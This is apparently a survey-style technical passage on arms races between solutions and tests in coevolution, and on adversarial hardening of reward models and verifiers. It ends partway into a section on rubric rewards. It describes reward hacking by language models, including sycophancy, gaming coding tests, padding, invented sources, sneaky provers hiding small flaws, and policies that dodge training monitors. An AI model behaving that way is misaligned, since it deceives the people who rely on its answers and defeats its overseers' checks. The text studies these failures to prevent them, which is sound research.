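The cause is intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) uses three number games to show that very simple settings can produce it. Suppose, in a game of this kind, that each player has two numbers, and a contest compares only the position where the players' numbers are closest. Let A be (1, 7), B be (5, 6) and C be (2, 4). A beats B because 7 is more than 6, B beats C because 6 is more than 4, and C beats A because 2 is more than 1. If the real goal is a high total, a population that moves from A to C wins its contests while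 its total falls from 8 to 6.

Disengagement happens when one population gets so far ahead that the results carry no information. Watson and Pollack's "greater than" game shows this with single numbers, where the higher number wins. Here is a generation in which every test defeats every solution:

| Solution | Contests won against tests 53, 55 and 60 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
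| 50 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The solution with 50 is better than the one with 40, but selection can't favour it because their fitness is the same. All three tests have a fitness of 1, so selection can't distinguish them either. Both populations now change only through random mutation. Tests that are too easy have the same effect, because all the solutions then have a fitness of 1 and all the tests have a fitness of 0.

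Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, simulated an arms race between a population of 25 solutions and a population of 25 tests. Each member was a string of 100 bits, and its value was the number of ones. When mutations were equally likely to produce a one or a zero, both populations reached 100 ones. In another run, 75% of mutations in the tests produced a one, compared with 25% in the solutions. Both populations climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150, and then the tests moved so far ahead that selection stopped acting on either population. The tests then drifted up to about 75 ones, and the solutions fell back to about 25.

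Forgetting can happen without intransitivity or a large lead. Once a sorting program can handle repeated numbers, tests with repeated numbers stop winning and die out. A mutation can then break this ability without lowering the program's fitness. The same thing happens in iterated RLHF when a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons overrates padded answers again.

Overspecialisation happens when the tests check only part of the goal. If all the current test lists are out of order only in the first half, a network can get full marks without sorting the second half. Watson and Pollack found that several dimensions of quality can be enough to make coevolution oscillate or fail, even without intransitive superiority.

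Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, describe mediocre stable states, in which both populations keep returning to a small set of strategies. Neither population has to find better strategies to keep winning its share of the contests, but the contests stay close, which looks like healthy competition.

Rewarding variety is an obvious response, but it did not lead to better solutions when Gomes and colleagues tried it with simulated predators and prey. They used novelty search, which selects for behaviour unlike anything seen before. When they applied it to both populations, the predators' coverage of the possible behaviours rose from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is complete coverage. But the best prey escaped in only 37% of trials against a common set of opponents, compared with 50% under ordinary coevolution, and the best predators did no better. This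 was partly because much of the search went into behaviours that worked badly.

### Measuring progress between moving opponents

Fitness in coevolution is always relative to the current opponents, so it can't show whether either side is improving. In the "greater than" game, each population wins about half its contests when both average 20, and still wins about half when both later average 80. In the rock-paper-scissors example, fitness jumps between 0 and 1 without any progress. A rise in one side's fitness could also mean that the other side has got worse.

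In 1995, Cliff and Miller called this problem "tracking the Red Queen", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Their solution, CIAO (current individual versus ancestral opponents), tests the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from earlier generations. In a successful arms race, that individual beats nearly all of them, and the oldest most easily. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, it beats some old opponents and loses to others in a repeating pattern.

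*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against earlier ones, and global progress is against all possible opponents, including new ones. A CIAO test can establish only historical progress, so solutions that beat old opponents may not be good in general.

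Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds opponents from later generations, which the individual can't have adapted to. Beating them is stronger evidence, but all the opponents still come from one run and may have the same weaknesses. Opponents from a separate run, or written by hand, are more independent. When Noble and Watson evolved poker players, for example, they included hand-written strategies as a fixed standard for comparison.

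A fixed outside set of strategies provides a stable reference for measuring progress, as long as selection doesn't use it. Once the players beat every strategy in the set, though, it can't measure further improvement, and it doesn't reveal weaknesses that its strategies don't exploit.

These checks can take a lot of computation. A master tournament between the champions of 1,000 generations needs a million contests, though sampling every tenth generation cuts this to 10,000. Researchers usually run the tournament after the search has finished, so it can show that the last 500 generations cycled through the same strategies but can't prevent it.

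### Remedies and their costs

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed three remedies, which Casas explains. One of them, competitive fitness sharing, makes each test worth one point, divided equally among the solutions that pass it. Suppose nine solutions pass tests 1 to 4 and fail test 5, while a tenth passes only test 5. Ordinary scoring gives each of the nine 4 points and the tenth 1 point, so selection would probably remove the only solution that passes test 5. With sharing, each of the nine gets $4/9$, or about 0.44 points, and the tenth still gets 1.

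This keeps rare abilities from being lost, which helps against overspecialisation and forgetting. The drawback is that, in the same example, a solution that fails four tests out of five now ranks first. The method relies on later generations to combine that solution's rare ability with the common ones.

Shared sampling reduces the number of contests by choosing a small but varied set of opponents. It starts with the individual that won the most contests in the last generation, then adds others that beat the opponents that individual lost to. With 10 opponents instead of 100, a generation of 100 solutions takes 1,000 contests instead of 10,000. But a weakness that only the unselected opponents exploit will go unnoticed in that generation, and the method chooses opponents using results that are a generation old.

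The hall of fame keeps the best member of every generation as an extra opponent. This counters forgetting in the same way as keeping old comparisons in iterated RLHF, and it has similar drawbacks. After 1,000 generations, testing 100 solutions against every old champion takes 100,000 contests, ten times as many as testing them against the current population of 100. The current tests would also make up only 9% of the opponents, so solutions would face little pressure to fix the weaknesses those tests had just exposed. Drawing a random sample from the hall of fame, as Gomes and colleagues did, reduces the number of contests but does not restore that pressure.

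The hall of fame can also lead evolution to settle too early. According to Simione and Nolfi, robots that Nolfi and Floreano evolved against the full archive got steadily better at beating old opponents by fitting the archive, but ended up less effective than robots evolved without it.

Cartlidge and Bullock deal with disengagement by making tests less aggressive. They introduced reduced virulence in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), which takes its idea from natural parasites that do not kill their hosts. If a test defeats a share $x$ of the solutions it meets, its fitness is

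$$f(x, v) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where the virulence $v$ is between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest when $x = v$.

| Share of solutions defeated | Fitness, $v = 1$ | Fitness, $v = 0.75$ | Fitness, $v = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With $v = 1$, the ranking of the tests is the same as under ordinary scoring. With $v = 0.5$, tests that defeat exactly half the solutions score highest, and a test that defeats all of them scores zero. This keeps the tests at a difficulty that still separates better solutions from worse ones. The formula can prevent disengagement but can't reverse it, because if every test already defeats every solution, every test has the same $x$ and so the same fitness, whatever $v$ is.

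The drawback is that evolution discards the hardest tests. A low $v$ can remove a test that reveals a serious fault in every current solution, just when an engineer would most like to keep it. Someone also has to choose $v$ in advance, and the right value can change during a run. A later version, autonomous virulence adaptation (AVA), adjusts $v$ after each generation to bring the population's average score towards 0.56.

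Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed substitution of the fittest, which has no settings to tune, as an alternative to AVA. It computes the gap $\delta$ between the two populations' average scores. If the gap has widened since the last generation, it replaces some of the best members of the leading population with copies of that population's worst, and some of the worst members of the trailing population with copies of that population's best. It also lowers every score in the leading population by $\delta$ and raises every score in the trailing one by the same amount. The number of replacements in a population of $n$ is $n\delta^{1/\delta}$, rounded up, which gives 7 for 25 members and a gap of 0.5.

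Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report results for 50 combinations of mutation bias. Substitution kept both populations engaged in all 50 trials for 38 of these combinations, compared with 12 for AVA. It did not produce better solutions, however. Its solutions reached the maximum in at least 40 of 50 trials for 20 combinations, compared with 21 for AVA. AVA was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because its designers had tuned it for a narrower range of biases and shorter runs. Progress requires informative contests, but a method that keeps them informative by discarding the best members can lose some of that progress.

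Pareto archives treat each test as a separate goal instead of adding up the results. They discard a solution only if another one does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. A solution with a rare ability therefore survives even if its total score is low, and keeping such solutions helps prevent forgetting.

But this rule discards almost nothing when there are many tests. If two solutions each have an independent 50% chance of passing any given test, the chance that one can replace the other falls from 62.5% with 2 tests to about 0.6% with 20.

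Simione and Nolfi add that the Pareto approach suits only problems without randomness, since one lucky win can make a solution look irreplaceable. Later versions prune the archive to limit its size, but Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge cite earlier work in which AVA evolved good sorting networks and maze-solving agents with much less computation than LAPCA, one of these pruned archives.

### Progress over 150,000 generations

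Simione and Nolfi tried to select for global progress directly. They evolved neural networks that controlled simulated robots in a square arena. Predators scored higher the sooner they touched the prey, and prey scored higher the longer they escaped. Each population had 80 members. The algorithm worked in phases of 100 generations:

1. Sort the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which robots do well against them, and take the best opponent from each group.
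2. For each of these ten opponents, choose the robot that does best against it.
3. Evolve the ten chosen robots against the ten opponents for 100 generations, keeping a mutated copy whenever it does at least as well as its parent.
4. Test the ten evolved robots and the 80 originals against all 80 opponents, and keep the best 80, giving more weight to results against strong opponents.

The predators and prey swapped roles every 500 generations. The last step matters most because it includes 70 opponents that the evolving robots did not face during the phase. A robot that has learned a trick against its ten training opponents but become worse against the rest will probably not survive this step.

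Simione and Nolfi evolved predators and prey together in five runs of 150,000 generations. In a master tournament, which pits individuals from different generations against each other, the final predators scored about 0.25 against the final prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against the final predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. The predators' score against their contemporaries fell during the run even though they became much better hunters, so anyone tracking only that score would have concluded that they were getting worse.

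The robots also showed evidence of global progress. Against the final opponents, predators kept improving significantly on their ancestors until generation 80,000, and prey until generation 120,000. A control version, in which every robot evolved against all 80 opponents with none held back for validation, showed neither historical nor global progress. Robots from the full method also did better against the control's robots than against opponents from their own condition.

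A simplified version kept the validation step but dropped the grouping of opponents and the extra weight for beating strong ones. It made progress for about as long as the full method, but its final robots were weaker. The validation step therefore seems to matter most, and varied opponents seem to speed up progress.

The validation opponents also evolve and are used in selection, so they are not an anchor. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that doing well against a limited set of them doesn't guarantee global progress, but argue that few strategies work against many different opponents without being good in general. Their results fit this argument, and they got similar results after adding an obstacle to the arena. But all the experiments used the same kind of robot and the same task, with five runs per condition, and none included a hall of fame for comparison.

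### When one side does not learn

Researchers can test whether progress depends on both sides adapting by stopping one of them from learning. Hill (2025) did this in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, using a simulated game and reinforcement learning instead of evolution. An attacker designs enemy units and chooses where they appear, and four defenders try to survive. Hill trained both sides together for 500 episodes, then repeated the training with one side acting at random throughout. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with the share of episodes in which each tactic appeared.

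| Training | Episode length (steps) | Attacker flanks | Attacker shields one unit with another | Defenders spread out | Defenders focus fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 83 | 94.0% | 98.2% | 92.6% | 81.4% |
| Only defenders learn | 216 | – | – | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Only attacker learns | 14 | 13.7% | 21.2% | – | – |

The tactics became common only when both sides learned. Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces them. However, a random opponent is weak as well as fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the tactics depend on the opponent's adaptation or its strength. A better control would be to train an opponent, freeze it, and then train the other side against it. If the tactics still appeared, a strong fixed opponent would be enough to produce them.

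The episode lengths don't show which training works better either, because the defenders who survived for 216 steps faced random attacks, while those who survived for 83 faced a trained attacker. To compare the training methods, Hill would have needed to test both teams against the same set of attackers. Cliff and Miller described this measurement problem.

In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) score each strategy partly against a sample of current opponents and partly against a "marker", an earlier opponent that stays the same until a set of conditions for replacing it is met. The marker gives selection a stable reference, and replacing it prevents the strategies from adapting to a single opponent for too long.

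The marker method, which uses one fixed reference at a time, was tested on rock-paper-scissors games with 3, 100 and 1,000 moves. With 3 moves, it stopped the cycling and removed about 99% of the initial KL divergence from equilibrium, while the same evolutionary method without a marker moved slightly further away. The marker method removed about 62% of the divergence with 100 moves and only about 4% with 1,000, despite a much larger budget of evaluations.

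## Training the evaluator against outputs that fool it

Engineers can also use an arms race to make a learned evaluator harder to fool. They train another model to produce outputs that the evaluator scores too highly, then retrain the evaluator on those outputs. This can reveal a weakness before the main search finds it. Labelling these outputs is harder than with sorting networks, though, because it isn't obvious whether a high score for an unusual answer is a mistake.

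### The generator-discriminator game

The idea comes largely from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial examples, such as images. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Both train on the same objective, with opposite aims:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

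If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the objective is $2\log 0.9 \approx -0.21$, close to its maximum of zero. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives every image 0.5, the objective falls to $2\log 0.5 \approx -1.39$.

In a generative adversarial network, the generator is the search and the discriminator is the evaluator. The discriminator always trains on the generator's current output, and nobody has to label the images by hand because engineers already know which ones are real. These labels show only where an image came from, which is enough when the goal is to imitate the data. But an answer's origin is a poor guide to its quality, so adversarial training needs another source of labels when the goal is to answer a question well.

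### Why the two sides may never settle

Even with perfect labels, two models that keep improving against each other may not converge. In the game $f(x, y) = xy$, for example, one player changes $x$ to make $f$ smaller and the other changes $y$ to make it larger. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither player gains by moving alone.

Suppose $x$ is the amount of padding in a policy's answers, compared with the ideal amount, and $y$ is the evaluator's penalty for each unit of padding. The policy adjusts $x$ to reduce its total penalty $xy$. The evaluator raises $y$ while answers are too long and lowers it while they are too short. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

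$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps the players are $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ times as far away as when they started.

The players circle the solution because each responds to the other's current position. By the time the policy has cut its answers to the right length, the penalty is high, so it keeps cutting. Simultaneous steps also push the players slightly away from the solution. If they take turns, so that $y$ responds to the newest $x$, this drift disappears but the circling continues. Their distance from the solution then stays within about 5% of its starting value, and each lap takes about 63 steps.

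The average position over many laps does approach the solution. This is one reason to train an evaluator on past opponents as well as the current one, as evolutionary search does with archives. A pull towards a fixed point also helps. If both players shrink their numbers by 1% at each simultaneous step, their distance from the solution falls to 0.7% of its initial value after 1,000 steps. The pull works this well because the fixed point happens to be the solution. In language-model training, a KL penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point, which may be some way from the best policy.

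### Labels from known answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted a language model to write solutions that people could easily check. They used school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, and adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The prover is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

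Each round has two phases:

1. Train a verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in both roles against this verifier, until the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both models return to their original weights before the next round, so only the data carry over. The sneaky prover fooled each verifier, but it needed more training steps in later rounds.

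Kirchner and colleagues also gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the current helpful prover, and checked whether the solution it ranked highest was correct. Later verifiers did better on their own round's solutions than earlier verifiers had done on theirs. This is close to a direct test of whether the verifier keeps pace with the prover, because it uses current outputs and known answers. But the prover was trained to be correct, so the test doesn't measure the verifier's error on deliberate attacks.

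In one version of the prover's reward, any solution that didn't suit the role (a wrong one from the helpful prover or a correct one from the sneaky prover) got a fixed penalty, however convincing it was. With this reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in the third round than in the first. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles. A verifier can then tell their solutions apart by style without learning anything about correctness, so hard examples are most useful when they resemble good answers in everything except the error.

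The size of the verifier mattered too. Training worked when pretraining the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to pretrain the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, later verifiers did not become more robust, possibly because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these sizes.

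Later work has kept the exact labels but updated the evaluator more often. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, retrain a reward model at every step of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They take labels from Math-Verify, a program that extracts an answer and compares it with a reference. On a benchmark, 345 of the 360 answers that Math-Verify accepted were correct. But 204 of the 738 answers it rejected were correct too, usually because it could not read their format. Cooper therefore relies on its acceptances and gets wrong answers another way. Each training step runs as follows:

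```
for each problem:
    the policy writes 16 answers
    the reward model scores them, with the reference answer in view
    good = a random answer that the rule accepts
    bad  = a copy of good that an assistant model alters to end wrongly
           (repeat until the rule rejects it)
update the policy towards answers with above-average scores
update the reward model to score each good above its bad
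```

The reward model learns from each pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The altered copy has much the same style as the original, so style does little to distinguish them. However, the policy did not write the wrong answers, so an exploit it discovers may never appear among the labelled mistakes. If the rule accepts none of the 16 answers to a problem, the reward model gets no update from that problem, even though a policy may have the most to gain from an exploit there.

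The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(These are the means of the published benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues print 54.9 and 38.9 for the first two Qwen averages, which do not match their own scores.)

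With the fixed reward model, the policy learned to earn almost the maximum reward while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the reward model prevented this. But Math-Verify alone did almost as well as Cooper, so a learned evaluator added little on problems that a rule could check.

Hong and colleagues also report that the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The updates therefore did no general damage, but this accuracy is not evidence that the reward model kept up with the policy. The fixed reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and its score would have stayed the same even while the policy exploited it.

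### Assuming that the reference is better

Most requests to a language model have no answer that a program can check. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces the check with an assumption, which is that a reference answer is always better than the policy's answer. The policy $\pi$ and the reward model $r$ play

$$\min_r \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{reference}}[r(y)]$$

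The policy tries to raise its own score, and the reward model tries to widen the gap between the reference answers and the policy's. Two constraints keep the policy near its starting point and the reward model near human preferences. In practice, the reward model trains on two sets of comparisons, with a weight $\beta_2$ on the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{reference} \succ \text{policy}) + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{human comparisons})$$

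Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model and the policy take turns to train, with one pass through the data each.

The experiments used policies with 7 billion parameters and reference answers from GPT-4. An ordinary reward model ranked 63.0% of held-out human comparisons correctly. The adversarially trained reward models reached 66.7% in the first round, 67.1% in the second and 67.6% in the third. The first-round model was trained on samples from the starting policy, before that policy had changed. The first 3.7 points of improvement therefore came from adding comparisons with GPT-4's answers, and the later rounds, in which the policy and reward model adapted to each other, added 0.9 points.

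Without the human comparisons, accuracy fell to 56.6%, and the reward model was too poor to train a policy. A discriminator trained only to separate GPT-4's answers from the policy's is therefore a bad measure of quality. Starting each round from the previous reward model, instead of from the base model, gave the best policy in the second round but failed in the third, as the reward model's probabilities became less and less accurate.

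The adversarial method improved the policies. When trained with DPO, the policy beat its starting model in 74.2% of comparisons, against 68.9% with the ordinary reward model. But the ordinary reward model was not trained on GPT-4's answers, so the extra data may explain the difference. GPT-4 was also one of the judges, although human annotators who compared answers to 100 prompts favoured the adversarial method too.

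The assumption becomes less accurate as the policy improves. If the policy's answer is better than the reference in 10% of cases, 10% of the new labels are wrong. When the two are equally good, half the labels are wrong, and the reward model can learn only the difference in style. If the policy improves further, most of the labels are wrong, and the reward model learns to give better answers lower scores. The assumption was reasonable for a small model in 2023 with GPT-4 as its reference. The method has no suitable reference for a policy that is already better than any available one.

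### Assuming that disagreement means error

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, point out that prover-verifier training needs tasks with a rule-based check. Their own method, Adv-RM, extends adversarial training to general requests by using a second reward model as a referee. An adversarial policy searches for answers that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores badly. Its reward for an answer $y$ is

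$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = \begin{cases} R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y) & \text{if } R_1(y) > T \\ R_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the target model's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below this threshold always earns less than one above it.

The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the referee gets a reward of 21, whereas one that scores 3 and −0.5 gets 8. The adversarial policy therefore mostly searches for answers to which the referee gives low scores, as long as the target scores them above average.

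Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers with unusually large disagreement and pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. They always label the ordinary answer as better, then add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Adding more pairs than that made the final policy worse, perhaps because the high-disagreement answers were too similar.

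The attacks worked on three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. One Nvidia model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and another accepted text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed the attack in 100% of the pairs for the Skywork model, and in 83% and 79% for the other two. An older attack, replacing words with synonyms, succeeded in no more than 20% of pairs.

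The human results also give a rough idea of how reliable the labels are. For the two Nvidia models, up to about a fifth of the pairs may not have contained a clearly worse answer, yet the method would label them all the same way. Language models used as judges disagreed about the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, with DeepSeek-R1 confirming 71% of them and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the same answers can fool such judges.

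In a simulation with a gold model, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for adversarial answers. Part of the stronger correlation probably arises because the attack looks for answers that the referee scores badly, and the referee has learned from the gold model. For ordinary answers, disagreement could just as well mean that the referee has underrated a good answer of an unfamiliar kind. Adv-RM would then train the target to underrate it too. The attack also misses any errors that both reward models share.

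Even so, the hardened reward models were more useful in RLHF. Policies kept improving on their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's average score, or with random answers from other prompts added to the training data. In the simulation, policies' peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality didn't collapse afterwards, so engineers had more time to stop training. The full procedure took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

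### Adding an auditor to a frozen reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network to recognise answers that exploit it. This Auditor reads the reward model's internal values for an answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuine. A Hacker, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, looks for answers with a high reward that the Auditor also accepts. It maximises

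$$R(y) + 0.5\,\log A(y)$$

minus a KL penalty. If the Auditor is certain that an answer is genuine, the second term is zero. At $A = 0.1$ it costs the Hacker about 1.15 points.

The Auditor's genuine examples are human-preferred answers that also pass a task-specific check. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are actually good, Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with a score

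$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

The first quantity, $C$, measures how closely two directions inside the reward model match: the direction from a rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, and the direction from that rejected answer to the preferred one. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. The second, $G$, is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then $G = 2$. The Hacker's answer then gets $S = 1.8$ if $C = 0.1$, which makes it look like an exploit, but only 0.2 if $C = 0.9$.

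An excellent answer of a new kind could also have a high $G$ and a low $C$, so the filter can mistake real progress for an exploit. The risk depends on the task. Among the high-scoring answers that the researchers verified, 303 of 305 in a coding task were exploits, so flagging almost any of them would have been correct. In a test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), 32 of 106 were genuine.

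Several features of the training address the problems in the $xy$ game and in evolutionary arms races. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors, which reduces overshooting. After a warm-up period, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is evading it, so that neither side gets too far ahead. The Auditor also trains again on up to 1,000 old answers that were difficult for it. When this limit was 250, the share of coding solutions that gamed the tests after the final training was 25.0%, compared with 18.4% when it was 1,000.

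In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. On a test set, genuine answers had an average $R$ of 0.91 and an average $A$ of 0.89, while exploits averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a genuine answer with those average values would earn 0.72 and an exploit would earn 0.04. The formula needs $R$ to be positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

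The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the second-last column shows what happened when the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers without using the Auditor.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
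| Coding solutions that game the tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Coding solutions that pass hidden tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor prevented more exploitation than retraining the reward model on the same attacks did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the Auditor working continuously, whereas retraining is a one-time repair. But the Auditor is also a one-time repair, because it is frozen while the policy trains. A more likely reason is that the reward model's internal values contain information that its single score leaves out.

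The Auditor mostly detects the kinds of exploit it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy also detected needlessly long answers, and vice versa. But Auditors trained on either task were only slightly better than chance at detecting coding exploits. If the final policy finds a new kind of exploit, the Auditor may not detect it.

### Attacking the hardened evaluator again

An evaluator can learn to recognise patterns in one attacker's outputs without becoming more accurate in general. A better test is to train a new attacker against the fully hardened evaluator and have an independent source judge the results.

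| Method | Source of hard examples | Source of labels | When the evaluator changes | Attack after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Sneaky prover | Known final answers | Every round | New attackers with three different rewards |
| Hong and colleagues | Assistant that alters correct answers | Rule-based check | Every training step | None reported |
| *Adversarial Preference Optimization* | The policy itself | Reference assumed better | Every pass through the data | None reported |
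| Bukharin and colleagues | Adversarial policy | Ordinary answer assumed better | Two rounds before RLHF | New attacker, same method |
| Beigi and colleagues | Hacker | Excess reward and direction | During the game, then frozen | No new Hacker reported |

Kirchner and colleagues did the most thorough test. They trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful prover, and two of the rewards they used were new to the verifier. From the second round onwards, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps. Against verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until the last of the five rounds. A longer attack might still succeed, and all the attackers came from the same family of models.

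Bukharin and colleagues trained a new adversarial policy against each hardened reward model, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack can only find answers on which the target and the referee disagree. Hardening trains the target to agree with the referee about such answers, so the attack would fail even where the referee was wrong. The longer RLHF runs are better evidence because other models judged the results.

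In the work of Beigi and colleagues, training the final policy is a partial test of the finished evaluator, because the policy starts afresh and gains reward by satisfying both the reward model and the Auditor. The policy still gamed 18.4% of the coding problems, up from 3.8% before reinforcement learning. A new Hacker would search for failures more aggressively and would probably find more.

### Settling on a less visible exploit

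An arms race between an evaluator and a policy can also end with an exploit that nobody involved can detect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that when the two adapt to each other, they often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. If a repair stops one exploit from earning reward, the policy can move to another that is harder to detect.

Suppose padding an answer earns three undeserved points and inventing a source earns two. The policy learns to pad. Annotators notice, and the next reward model takes the three points away, so the policy starts inventing sources instead. If the annotators don't check sources, they will rate these answers highly, and so will every later reward model. Training now looks stable, and the evaluator's error against the annotators' labels is close to zero, but checking the sources would show that the answers are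 no more honest than before.

The survey recommends outside preference data or adversarial competition to prevent this, and cites *Adversarial Preference Optimization* as an example of the second. But competition helps only if the labels can identify the exploit. A reward model that learns to prefer GPT-4's answers isn't trained to penalise invented sources if GPT-4's answers contain them too. Exploits can also go unpenalised when a monitor is added to the training reward, because the policy can learn to keep exploiting the task without showing the signs the monitor detects.

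The sneaky provers' errors became harder to spot as they were trained to fool the verifier. In early rounds, their wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to have a single small flaw, such as an equation that misstated one sentence of the problem. When GPT-4 rated each part of a solution separately, the average rating rose from round to round, while the worst part still scored very low. People who had 45 seconds per solution also caught fewer of the later errors, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws. The next verifier was still trained on correct labels because the final answers were known. If the timed readers had supplied the labels instead, more of the wrong solutions would have been labeled correct.

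## Rewriting the grading criteria during training

A reward model gives a score without reasons, so engineers who discover a new exploit have to label examples of it and retrain. If the evaluator is a rubric (a written list of criteria), they can add a line that penalises the exploit. Some recent methods make such changes automatically, sometimes at every training step.

### From a rubric to a reward

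Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something an answer should do and negative for a fault. A judge model reads the answer and gives a verdict $J_k$ on each criterion, usually 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts, divided by the total of the positive weights:

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The methods here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their scores. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

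Suppose four answers explain how to treat a child's fever at home:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable medicine | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists signs that need a doctor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
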